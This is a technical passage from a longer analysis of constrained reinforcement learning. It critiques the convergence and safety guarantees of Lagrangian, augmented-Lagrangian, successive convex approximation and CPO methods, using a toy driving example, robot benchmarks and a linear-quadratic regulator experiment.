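By Theorem 1, the pair $(\theta_k,\lambda_k)$ converges to a fixed point with probability 1. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy update is a noisy, discrete approximation of a differential equation whose solution increases the Lagrangian, so it converges by standard results on such approximations. The same argument then shows that the multiplier, which updates more slowly, also converges. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety, because the cap on $\lambda$ is finite at this stage and $\lambda$ can settle at the cap while the policy still violates the constraint.

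Feasibility comes from Assumption 2, which states that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. The very short proof of Lemma 1 combines this assumption with a cited result that gradient descent almost surely ends at a local minimum rather than at a saddle point or a local maximum. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the process converges to a feasible fixed point, provided that $\lambda_{\max}=\infty$. The multiplier must be unbounded because only a very large $\lambda$ makes the cost outweigh the reward in every case, so that gradient ascent on the Lagrangian amounts to gradient descent on the cost.

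Tessler and colleagues call the assumptions "mild" in the paper's introduction. In an appendix, they write that without Assumption 2 one can "only treat the constraint as a regularizing term for the policy", with a maximum strength of $\lambda_{\max}$.

The algorithm that Tessler and colleagues run in practice uses a critic, a second network that predicts future totals. A critic can learn only quantities that build up step by step, and some constraints, such as a limit on average torque, don't have that form. The algorithm therefore trains the policy against a surrogate cost, the discounted sum of per-step penalties, but still updates the multiplier using the original constraint. Tessler and colleagues claim in Theorem 2 that this algorithm converges to a feasible policy under the further assumption that every local minimum of the surrogate satisfies the original constraint.

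Reward Constrained Policy Optimization gives the example of a robot with a torque limit. Applying no torque is feasible and is a local minimum of both costs. According to the paper, this is enough if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting point, but that condition is hard to guarantee. In the running example, descent from $p=0.30$ never reaches the safe policy $p=1$.

### The method on the running example

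For the driver behind the cyclist, the Lagrangian and its slope are

$$L(p,\lambda)=1-p-\lambda(0.3+p-1.5p^2),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=-1-\lambda+3\lambda p.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0. The slope is then −1 everywhere, so $p$ falls to 0 from any starting point, including the perfectly safe $p=1$. At $p=0$ the slope is $-(1+\lambda)$, so increasing $\lambda$ only makes the slope more negative, and $p$ stays at 0. The violation therefore stays at 0.3, and $\lambda$ grows without limit.

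With constant step sizes of 0.1 for $p$ and 0.01 for $\lambda$, a run from $p=1$ reaches $p=0$ after ten updates, when $\lambda$ is about 0.03. After that, $p$ stays at 0 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.003 per update. If $\lambda$ is capped at $\lambda_{\max}$, $(p,\lambda)$ converges to $(0,\lambda_{\max})$, as it should under Theorem 1. Lemma 1 doesn't apply, because $p=0$ is an infeasible local minimum of the cost.

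Starting with a larger multiplier only delays the outcome. From $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=2$, the policy rises to $p=1$ in four updates. Its cost is then below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.002 per update. After about 750 updates, $\lambda$ drops below 0.5, the slope at $p=1$ turns negative, and $p$ falls to 0 in fewer than forty updates. The policy is therefore safe at update 700 but not at update 1,000.

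The run can't settle at the optimum in between, because gradient ascent on $p$ moves away from it. At $p\approx0.891$ and $\lambda\approx0.598$ the Lagrangian's slope in $p$ is zero, as the KKT conditions require, but its second derivative in $p$ is $3\lambda>0$, so the optimum is a minimum in $p$. With $\lambda$ held at 0.598, the Lagrangian is 0.109 at the optimum, 0.120 at $p=1$ and 0.821 at $p=0$. Ascent from $p=0.90$ leads to $p=1$, and from $p=0.88$ it leads to $p=0$.

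### Two variants that satisfy Assumption 2

The method can fail even when the cost has no bad local minimum. Lowering the cost of switching halfway from 1 to 0.5 removes that minimum. The expected cost becomes $0.5(1-p^2)$, which falls all the way from $p=0$ to $p=1$, so Assumption 2 holds. But the slope of the Lagrangian is now $\lambda p-1$, which is −1 at $p=0$ whatever the multiplier. With exact gradients, a run that starts with $\lambda=0$ still ends at $p=0$ with a cost of 0.5.

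Here $p=0$ is a local maximum of the cost. The proof of Lemma 1 rules out such points by citing a result about descent on a single fixed function. But in this variant the reward drives the policy to that maximum and holds it there, so the proof has a gap even when its main assumption is true.

With a switching cost of 0.4, the expected cost is $0.5-0.2p-0.3p^2$, and its slope is −0.2 or steeper everywhere. The policy again goes to $p=0$ first. When $\lambda$ passes 5, the slope of the Lagrangian at $p=0$ turns positive and $p$ rises to 1, where the cost is zero. The multiplier then falls below 1.25, $p$ returns to 0, and the cycle starts again. With a multiplier step of 0.01, each cycle has about 1,250 updates at $p=0$ and 1,875 at $p=1$. Shrinking the steps makes the cycles longer but never ends them, because the steps add up to infinity.

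This run contradicts the convergence result in Theorem 1. The two-timescale argument requires the resting point $\theta(\lambda)$ to change gradually with $\lambda$, but here it jumps between 0 and 1. Tessler and colleagues assume only "the standard stability assumption for the iterates" and bounded noise, and don't check this requirement.

The average cost over a cycle is 0.2, which meets the limit exactly, although 40% of the policies have a cost of 0.5. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that many proofs for multiplier methods guarantee only such an average, which is achieved by a mixture policy that picks one of the policies from the run at random. Storing every policy takes a lot of storage space, so practitioners usually deploy the last one, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

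### Six robots and a torque limit

Tessler and colleagues tested their method on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot had to move while keeping its average torque below 25%, to prolong the life of its motors. Training lasted one million steps. The multiplier started at 0, and its learning rate was 1/600 of the policy's. The table compares the results with ordinary training that ignores torque.

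| Robot | Torque with multiplier | Reward with multiplier | Torque without penalty | Reward without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 30.4% | 94.4 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 24.6% | 3364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 31.5% | 2610.7 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | 28.6% | 617.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 37.8% | 2989.5 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 36.7% | 1313.1 |

Three of the six robots ended above the torque limit, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues describe the solutions as feasible or near feasible, which is fair, but a designer who needed the limit to hold would have to reject half of them. These results neither refute nor confirm the theorem, which describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity. Torque is also an easy constraint for this method, since a robot can usually reduce it a little by pushing a little less.

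Adapting the multiplier worked better than guessing a fixed value. On Humanoid, none of the four fixed penalties tested brought torque below 25%. On Swimmer, a fixed penalty of 0.1 left torque at 32.8%, while a penalty of 100 cut torque to 2.4% and the reward to 11.7. Walker2d was an exception, because training without any penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times the reward.

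### Raising the cap

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) deals directly with what happens at the cap. Its method limits the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. According to Theorem 7, training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem.

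The proof works if the multiplier settles below the cap. If it settles at the cap while the policy still violates the constraint, Chow and colleagues call the result a spurious fixed point and acknowledge that their analysis cannot guarantee feasibility. Their algorithm then doubles the cap and trains again. They argue that raising the cap will always get rid of spurious fixed points because the multiplier must be bounded: "otherwise we can conclude that the problem is infeasible".

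Do their assumptions support this? They assume runs of bounded length, smooth policies, suitable step sizes and strict feasibility, which is Slater's condition. Only strict feasibility could bound the multiplier, and it does so if training finds a global maximum of the Lagrangian. Let $\bar\theta$ be a policy whose cost is below the limit by $s>0$, and let $\theta$ maximize $L(\cdot,\lambda)$ over all policies. Then

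$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d)\ \ge\ J_R(\bar\theta)+\lambda s.$$

If $\theta$ violates the constraint, this gives $\lambda<(J_R(\theta)-J_R(\bar\theta))/s$. For any larger $\lambda$, the maximizer must be feasible. In the running example, $\bar\theta$ can be $p=1$, with $s=0.2$. Rewards differ by at most 1, so any multiplier above 5 would be enough.

However, gradient ascent finds local maxima, and the bound fails for those. At $\lambda=10$ the Lagrangian is −2 at $p=0$ and 2 at $p=1$, but training stays at $p=0$. If the cap on $\lambda$ started at 10, Chow and colleagues' algorithm would keep doubling it, and after twenty doublings it would exceed ten million with $p$ still at 0. By their reasoning, the problem must then be infeasible, although a policy with zero cost exists. Using conditional value at risk instead of expected cost makes no difference. At $p=0$ every run of the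 policy costs 0.5, so the worst runs do too, and raising $p$ slightly makes some of them cost 1.

Assuming that the cost gradient never vanishes at an unsafe policy, as Tan and colleagues do for their drone, would support the remedy. Leaving aside bounds on the parameters, an unsafe policy can be a resting point only if $\nabla J_R=\lambda\nabla J_C$. If the reward gradient is never longer than $G$ and the cost gradient at unsafe policies is never shorter than $m$, this requires $\lambda\le G/m$, so a cap above $G/m$ removes every spurious fixed point. The variant with a switching cost of 0.4 meets the condition, with $G/m=5$. Raising the cap above 5 frees that run from $p=0$, but the run then enters the endless cycle. Chow and colleagues also state in their proof that the resting point varies smoothly with $\lambda$, which their assumptions don't imply.

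### Augmented Lagrangians

Multiplier training misses the optimum of the running example because the Lagrangian curves the wrong way there. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe this as a general limitation in nonconvex problems. The classic repair, which dates from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty. With $g(\theta)=J_C(\theta)-d$ and a penalty coefficient $c>0$, the augmented Lagrangian is

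$$L_c(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\frac{1}{2c}\Big[\max\{0,\lambda+c\,g(\theta)\}^2-\lambda^2\Big].$$

Each round maximizes $L_c$ over the policy and then sets $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\lambda+c\,g(\theta)\}$. The gradient of $L_c$ in $\theta$ is that of the ordinary Lagrangian with $\max\{0,\lambda+c\,g(\theta)\}$ in place of $\lambda$. A violation therefore raises the weight on the cost before the slower multiplier update does. *CSPO* notes that the penalty starts to act slightly before the policy reaches the limit.

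At the optimum of the running example, the second derivative of $L_c$ in $p$ is about $1.79-2.8c$, which is negative for any $c$ above 0.64. The optimum then becomes a local maximum, and ascent can settle there. With $c=10$ and $\lambda=0$, a run from any $p$ above roughly 0.406 reaches $p=0.851$ in the first round, 0.894 in the second and 0.891 in the third, with costs of 0.265, 0.195 and 0.200. The ordinary multiplier method failed from all of these starts.

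A run that starts below $p=0.406$ still falls to $p=0$. The slope of $L_c$ at $p=0$ is $-1-\max\{0,\lambda+0.3c\}$, which is negative for every $\lambda$ and $c$. A larger $c$ moves the dividing point toward $1/3$, where the cost peaks, but never past it. The 0.64 threshold is also only local. With $\lambda=0$ and $c$ below about 3.3, all starts lead to $p=0$.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove the local result in general. Under standard regularity conditions, a large enough $c$ and small enough steps make the method converge to any given strict local optimum from nearby starts, and every stable limit is a local optimum. They also relate the method to PI control, a popular modification of the multiplier update that adds a term $\omega\,(g(\theta_k)-g(\theta_{k-1}))$ to damp oscillations. With single gradient steps, PI control has the same stable limits as the augmented Lagrangian with $c=\omega$.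 In practice, nobody can tell how large $c$ must be without already knowing the solution, and a very large $c$ makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow training. *CSPO* adds that in deep reinforcement learning the method can make the multiplier grow aggressively and oscillate.

Global guarantees need much stronger assumptions. Lu and colleagues assume that in round $t$ a solver finds a policy within order $1/t^2$ of the global maximum of $L_c$. After order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the final policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible reward and violates each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. They prove this using occupancy measures, in which each round's problem is concave. They provide such a solver for policies stored as a table, and for log-linear policies if the approximation error is small enough, but not for neural networks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network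 for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise derives global optimality from the convexity of its constrained problem, but the problem can't be expected to be convex in a neural network's weights.

### When no policy is feasible

Designers sometimes impose constraints that no policy can satisfy together. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) shows that in such cases, if the problem is convex, the method approaches the least possible violation. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, prove convergence to solutions of the "closest feasible problem", which keeps the objective and shifts the constraints by the smallest amount that makes them satisfiable. If the constraints are $x\le0$ and $x\ge1$, the method settles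 at $x=\tfrac12$ and violates each by $\tfrac12$. Both multipliers then keep growing by $c/2$ per round, where $c$ is the penalty parameter.

Compromising between conflicting constraints is a poor answer when one matters more. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) give the constraints separate penalties and shrink the ratio of the less important constraint's penalty to the more important one's toward zero. If the problem is convex and the important constraints can be satisfied on their own, the method satisfies them in the limit, minimizes the violation of the others, and optimizes the objective among the policies that remain. In the small example, giving priority to $x\ge1$ leads to $x=1$.

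One test of the idea used a simulated car that learns to copy an expert driver. The car must brake hard enough to stop in time if a pedestrian steps onto the road, but a second constraint limits its total acceleration to 2.5. The expert brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3 and doesn't always stop in time. The collision rates below are from 2,000 simulated drives per learned policy.

| Policy | Collision rate |
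|---|---|
| Expert driver | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal priority | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car was more dangerous than its teacher because it could no longer brake hard. Treating the constraints equally left both partly violated, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't strictly apply to the car because the car's neural network is nonconvex in its weights, and the evidence comes from a single toy task.

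In a nonconvex problem, the method may find only a local minimum of the constraint violation. In the running example, it can settle at $p=0$ while the multiplier grows without bound. The multiplier also grows without bound when no feasible policy exists, so designers can't tell from its growth whether to relax the limit or restart training from somewhere else.

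## Successive convex approximation

A multiplier method weights the cost by a multiplier that it keeps adjusting. In the running example, the policy falls into the trap at $p=0$ while the multiplier is still too small. Yu and colleagues don't carry a multiplier from one update to the next. At each update they build simple approximations of the reward and the cost around the current policy, solve the resulting small constrained problem, and move part of the way toward its solution. Their main theorem applies to the original nonconvex CMDP, not its Lagrangian. When the theorem's conditions hold, the limit is a KKT point and therefore feasible.

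### One update

At update $k$ the algorithm runs the policy $\theta_k$ once, records the total reward and cost, and estimates their gradients from the same run. With hats for these estimates, it forms two quadratic surrogates:

$$\tilde R_k(\theta)=\hat J_R(\theta_k)+\hat\nabla J_R(\theta_k)^\top(\theta-\theta_k)-\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2,$$

$$\tilde C_k(\theta)=\hat J_C(\theta_k)+\hat\nabla J_C(\theta_k)^\top(\theta-\theta_k)+\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2.$$

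Each surrogate has the estimated value and slope at $\theta_k$. For any fixed $\tau>0$, the quadratic term makes the small problem convex and discourages long steps.

A single run is a poor guide to an expected cost. At the optimum of the running example, about 79% of runs cost nothing, 19% cost 1 and the rest cost 0.5, although the mean is 0.2. The algorithm therefore averages its surrogates over the updates,

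$$\bar C_k=(1-\rho_k)\,\bar C_{k-1}+\rho_k\,\tilde C_k,$$

and does the same for the reward. The weights $\rho_k$ shrink during training, and the policy's step size $\eta_k$ shrinks faster. The policy then hardly moves while the averages catch up with it, and the estimation errors die out.

Next, the algorithm solves

$$\bar\theta_k=\arg\max_\theta\ \bar R_k(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar C_k(\theta)\le d.$$

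This problem may have no solution even when the CMDP has plenty of feasible policies. At $p=0.35$, for instance, the exact cost surrogate with $\tau=1$ never drops below 0.66, far above the limit of 0.2. In that case the algorithm ignores the reward and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar C_k(\theta)\le d+\alpha,$$

which finds the policy with the lowest surrogate cost. Either way, the update is $\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_k)\theta_k+\eta_k\bar\theta_k$.

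With exact gradients, one constraint and no averaging, the solution of the fallback problem is $\theta_k-\nabla J_C(\theta_k)/(2\tau)$, if that point is within the allowed range. The fallback is then plain gradient descent on the cost, which already failed from some starting points in the running example.

### Three runs

With exact values, $\tau=1$ and full steps ($\eta_k=1$), the method moves from the safe policy $p=1$ to 0.905 and then to 0.891, with costs of 0.177 and 0.1996, and converges to the optimum. The multiplier method moved from the same starting point toward $p=0$ because its multiplier started at zero. Successive convex approximation applies the full limit from the first update. It converges to the optimum from any start above $p=1/3$, whatever the value of $\tau$, so it doesn't need a sufficiently large penalty coefficient.

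Starting from $p=0.30$, the small problem has no solution, and the fallback moves the policy to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0. The cost surrogate built at $p=0$ is $0.5+p+\tau p^2$, which is lowest in the allowed range at $p=0$. The policy therefore stays there, with a violation of 0.3, for every $\tau$ and every step size.

The multiplier method cycled endlessly on the variant with a switching cost of 0.4, in which the cost falls all the way from $p=0$ to $p=1$. On the same variant, successive convex approximation starting at $p=0$ becomes feasible on the fifth update and then settles at the optimum, $p\approx0.721$.

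### Theorem 4

Yu and colleagues assume that the sampled rewards and costs are smooth in the parameters, that the parameters stay in a closed and bounded set, and that the first step size is small enough. They also require either that the initial policy is feasible or that every stationary point of the violation-minimizing problem is feasible (Assumption 3). If a subsequence of the policies converges to $\tilde\theta$, then by Theorem 4 the averaged surrogates along a subsequence converge to limiting functions $\hat R$ and $\hat C$. If some $\theta$ also satisfies $\hat C(\theta)<d$, then $\tilde\theta$ is a stationary (KKT) point of the CMDP with probability 1.

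The convergent subsequence excludes very little, since every sequence in a closed and bounded set has one. It does mean that the theorem allows a run to wander among several KKT points without settling on any. On the cost, the proof gives more than the theorem states, namely

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}J_C(\theta_k)\le d\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Yu and colleagues' result guarantees that, for any margin, however small, every policy after some point in training exceeds the limit by no more than that margin. In this respect it is much stronger than Tan and colleagues' theorem for the drone, which guaranteed this only for some later policy. It applies to the last iterate of a sufficiently long run, not just to an average. But it includes no rate, so it doesn't establish how long the run must be.

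Yu and colleagues call the requirement $\hat C(\theta)<d$ Slater's condition, but it concerns the limiting surrogate and not the true cost. Because the averages catch up with the policy, the limiting surrogate is

$$\hat C(\theta)=J_C(\tilde\theta)+\nabla J_C(\tilde\theta)^\top(\theta-\tilde\theta)+\tau\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2.$$

If the constraint is tight at $\tilde\theta$, this function drops below $d$ exactly when some allowed direction reduces the cost to first order, because the linear term outweighs the quadratic one for a short enough step. The condition is therefore equivalent to MFCQ at the end of the run, so nobody can check it before the run.

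When the limit is zero, MFCQ fails, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a KKT point. The bound on the cost depends on the feasible start or on Assumption 3, not on MFCQ.

### What Assumption 3 rules out

Assumption 3 concerns the problem

$$\min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d+\alpha.$$

With one constraint, $\alpha$ equals $J_C(\theta)-d$ at a stationary point, and the stationary points are those of the cost, including its maxima and saddle points. The assumption requires the cost to be within the limit at all of these points.

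In the running example, two of them do not: the peak at $p=1/3$, where $\alpha\approx0.467$, and $p=0$, where $\alpha=0.3$. The run from 0.30 got stuck at $p=0$, so the assumption excludes that failure only by ruling out problems like this one. The corresponding assumption in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* covers only local minima of the cost, so it would allow the peak but not $p=0$.

In the paper's published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer thought Assumption 3 was too strong, writing that it "basically guarantees that the problem is always solvable with any kind of method". That goes a little too far, because the variant with a switching cost of 0.4 satisfies the assumption and the multiplier method still cycles on it forever. But the reviewer has a point about safety, because under Assumption 3 one can usually find a feasible policy by descending on the cost.

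Where the assumption may fail, Yu and colleagues suggest looking for a feasible policy first, or training from several starting points until one run reaches a feasible policy, which can then serve as the starting policy. They add that finding one is not always straightforward.

### Where the proof comes from

The method and the core of the proof come from wireless engineering. *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Liu, Lau and Kananian, 2018) aimed to set antenna signals so that average data rates or transmit power stayed within limits even though the channels vary randomly. Its Theorem 1 requires a feasible start. The paper shows that the algorithm converges from an infeasible start either to stationary points of the original problem or to an "undesired set", which contains the infeasible stationary points of the largest constraint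 violation, $\max_i g_i(\theta)$.

Assumption 3 amounts to assuming that the undesired set is empty. In their proof, Yu and colleagues check that their surrogates meet the technical conditions of Liu and colleagues' earlier paper, then cite its lemma for the bound on the cost. The safety part of Theorem 4 is therefore Liu and colleagues' result applied to policies.

The proof shows that a run with a feasible start avoids the undesired set because it stays in a connected region around the start where the violation is at most $\alpha_C/2$. Here $\alpha_C$ is the smallest violation at any undesired point, which is 0.3 in the running example. For the driver, the region is the range from $p\approx0.793$ to 1. Early in training the averaged surrogates are unreliable, but the steps are so small that the policy can't move far. Once the surrogates are accurate, each update reduces the violation whenever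 it exceeds a small threshold. The policy therefore never leaves the region and can't reach the trap, which lies outside it.

In the proof, how small the first step must be depends on how long the surrogates take to become accurate, which depends on the noise in the particular run. If the step size is fixed in advance, there will always be some unlucky runs that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose training starts at $p=0.95$, which is feasible, and the sampled drives include none in which the driver switches halfway. The estimates then leave out the highest-cost outcome, and a long enough streak of such samples can move $p$ below $1/3$. Smaller steps make this less likely but not impossible. For noisy training near a trap, the argument therefore supports a guarantee with high probability, and the "almost surely" in both theorems is too strong. Liu and colleagues remark that in their simulations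 the algorithm converged even when the first step was not small.

Starting from a feasible policy also doesn't guarantee that policies stay feasible during training. The estimates are noisy, and the cost surrogate can fall below the true cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraints of the approximate problem and still exceed the true limit. Methods that preserve feasibility at every step need bounds that this one doesn't use. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers asked about safety during training, and the published paper states that the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

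*Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for General Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2019) gives another way to avoid the undesired set. It adds a slack variable to each constraint, which records how far the solution is allowed to exceed the limit. The user can then start the method anywhere and rerun it from random starting points until a run ends with zero slack. This check on the result replaces an assumption about the problem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any run will pass it. The number of reruns can also grow very quickly with the number of separate traps, as it did with ten copies of the running example.

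### The experiment

Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state $x_t$ is a list of 15 numbers and the control $u_t$ a list of 8. They evolve by

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad u_t=-Fx_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are random matrices and the policy is the matrix $F$, with 120 entries to learn. The objective, to be minimized, is a quadratic function of states and controls summed over time. The constraint limits a second function of the same form.

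Yu and colleagues started training from $F=0$, which applies no control and was infeasible by design. They also set the limit so that the unconstrained optimum would violate it. In the run they plot, the policy became feasible after about 100 iterations, and the objective then generally decreased. They repeated the experiment 50 times, compared the results with a Lagrangian method that follows Chow and colleagues, and reported means and standard deviations.

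| Method | Lowest objective | Updates to reach it | Updates to come within 0.02% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive convex approximation | 30.689 ± 0.114 | 2,001 ± 1,172 | 604 ± 722 |
| Lagrangian | 30.693 ± 0.113 | 7,492 ± 1,780 | 5,464 ± 2,116 |

The objective values are nearly the same, so the advantage is in speed, by a factor of nearly four in reaching the lowest value and nine in reaching the approximate one. The table counts updates, not computing time, and an update that solves a constrained problem takes more computation than a gradient step. It also lists no final constraint values, but Yu and colleagues report that all 50 runs reached a feasible policy and conclude that they did not need Assumption 3.

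In fact, the assumption very probably holds for this problem. Yu and colleagues mention a known result that policy gradient finds the global optimum of the unconstrained regulator, and the formula for the gradient shows why. For the constraint cost it is

$$\nabla J_C(F)=2\big[(R+B^\top PB)F-B^\top PA\big]\,\Sigma,$$

where $R$ holds the weights on the controls, $P$ gives the future cost from each state under $F$, and $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $x_tx_t^\top$ over time. The starting states vary in all 15 directions, so $\Sigma$ is invertible and the gradient can vanish only if the bracket is zero. That happens when $F$ already chooses the best control at each step, given that $F$ will also choose all the later ones. For this problem, such a controller is optimal. The constraint cost therefore has no stationary point other than its global minimum, which is feasible whenever the problem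 has a feasible solution with linear control.

So although the cost is nonconvex in $F$, the experiment contains no trap like $p=0$. It shows that the fallback works from an infeasible start when descent on the cost is bound to succeed. The costs of neural policies don't have this structure in general, so the experiment can't tell us how often a neural policy would get stuck.

### Neural policies

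Later work extends the proof to neural networks but still requires a feasible starting point. Wang, Liu and Lin (2023), in *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence*, use networks for both the policy and the critic. To reduce interaction with the environment, they update the critic only once or a few times per policy update and reuse data from earlier policies. Both shortcuts bias the gradient estimates, but they prove that training from a feasible initial point still converges to a KKT point with probability 1. In one of their examples, a simulated car must push a box to a goal, with a cost of 1 for entering a hazardous area and 10 for touching a pillar. An untrained network may not meet a limit on that cost, in which case it would not be a feasible initial point.

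*Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* trains a policy that is a random mixture of a new neural network, networks trained on related tasks, and hand-written rules. The convergence theorem assumes that the initial mixture is feasible, but the algorithm does not ensure this, since it initializes the new network at random and gives every policy in the mixture the same weight. In an experiment on transmit power with limits on each user's average delay, the mixture had three members, so an untrained network made a third of the decisions at the start. The paper acknowledges that training from an infeasible start can get trapped near an undesired stationary point. A simple remedy would be to put nearly all the initial weight on the hand-written rule, provided that the rule meets the delay limits, which one could test before training.

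Even with a feasible start, the theorem allows the limit point to violate each constraint by a small error, which disappears only as the critic network becomes infinitely wide. A designer who needs a constraint to hold exactly would have to train against a slightly stricter one, and the theorem gives no numerical value for the margin.

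## Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound on each update

Yu and colleagues' theorem is about the end of a long run and allows earlier policies to break the constraint. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) bound the cost of the policy after each update, but they don't prove that training converges. They claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in the abstract. Such a guarantee matters most when training can do harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expect training to move from simulation to the real world, because simulators have trouble capturing things such as interactions with people.

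### From one policy to the next

Suppose an update replaces the policy $\pi$ with $\pi'$. The advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ all along. Write $\rho_\pi(s)$ for the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits state $s$, which is its occupancy measure summed over actions. A standard identity gives the change in cost:

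$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over states that $\pi'$ visits, and nobody has run $\pi'$ yet. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_\pi$, from which it already has samples. Let

$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|$$

be the worst-case expected advantage. The swap changes the average by at most $\epsilon_C\,\|\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. Achiam and colleagues then prove that

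$$\|\rho_{\pi'}-\rho_\pi\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the summed difference between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can send the agent somewhere else for the rest of the run, and under discounting the rest of the run counts for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

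The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also measures how differently two policies act, and it is easier to work with in training. If $\bar D_{KL}$ is its average over the states that $\pi$ visits, the average of $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}/2}$. The error in the predicted cost is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\bar D_{KL}}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$.

CPO keeps this error in check with a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the approximation to be useful. Each update solves

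$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{C_i}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d_i\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $A^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage for the reward and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region. Proposition 2 concerns any $\pi_{k+1}$ related to $\pi_k$ by this update, for any set of policies that contains $\pi_k$:

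$$J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1})-d_i\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\epsilon_{C_i},$$

where $\epsilon_{C_i}$ is the worst-case expected advantage for the $i$-th cost, with $\pi_k$ as the old policy and $\pi_{k+1}$ as the new one.

The bound is relative to the limit $d_i$, not the previous policy's cost, so excesses don't add up from one update to the next. It also holds when the current policy is already over the limit, if the update problem has a solution.

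A companion result limits how far the reward can fall in one update, using the same expression with the reward's advantages in place of the cost's. Achiam and colleagues write that CPO inherits this bound, but the proof relies on the current policy being a candidate solution to the update problem. When the current policy breaks the constraint, it isn't a candidate, and the reward can fall by more than the bound.

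### How much excess the bound allows

Take $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the values that *CSPO* uses when it tests CPO. With $\delta=0.01$, a policy could raise the probability of an action from 50% to about 57% in every state. Suppose the worst-case expected advantage is 0.1, a tenth of the cost of one unsafe step if each such step costs 1. The allowed excess is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140.$$

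The usual cost limit in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, is 25 per episode. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so every policy satisfies a bound of 165.

Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the excess to about 563 for the same advantage. Their limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The 0.1 limit applied to a task where the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up, and the map holds only eight bombs.

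Shrinking $\delta$ tightens the bound slowly. If $\epsilon_C$ stays the same, $\delta$ must be cut to a quarter to halve the excess that the bound allows. A small $\delta$ also does not ensure a small $\epsilon_C$, because the trust region limits the policy's average change over visited states, whereas $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, including ones that the current policy almost never reaches.

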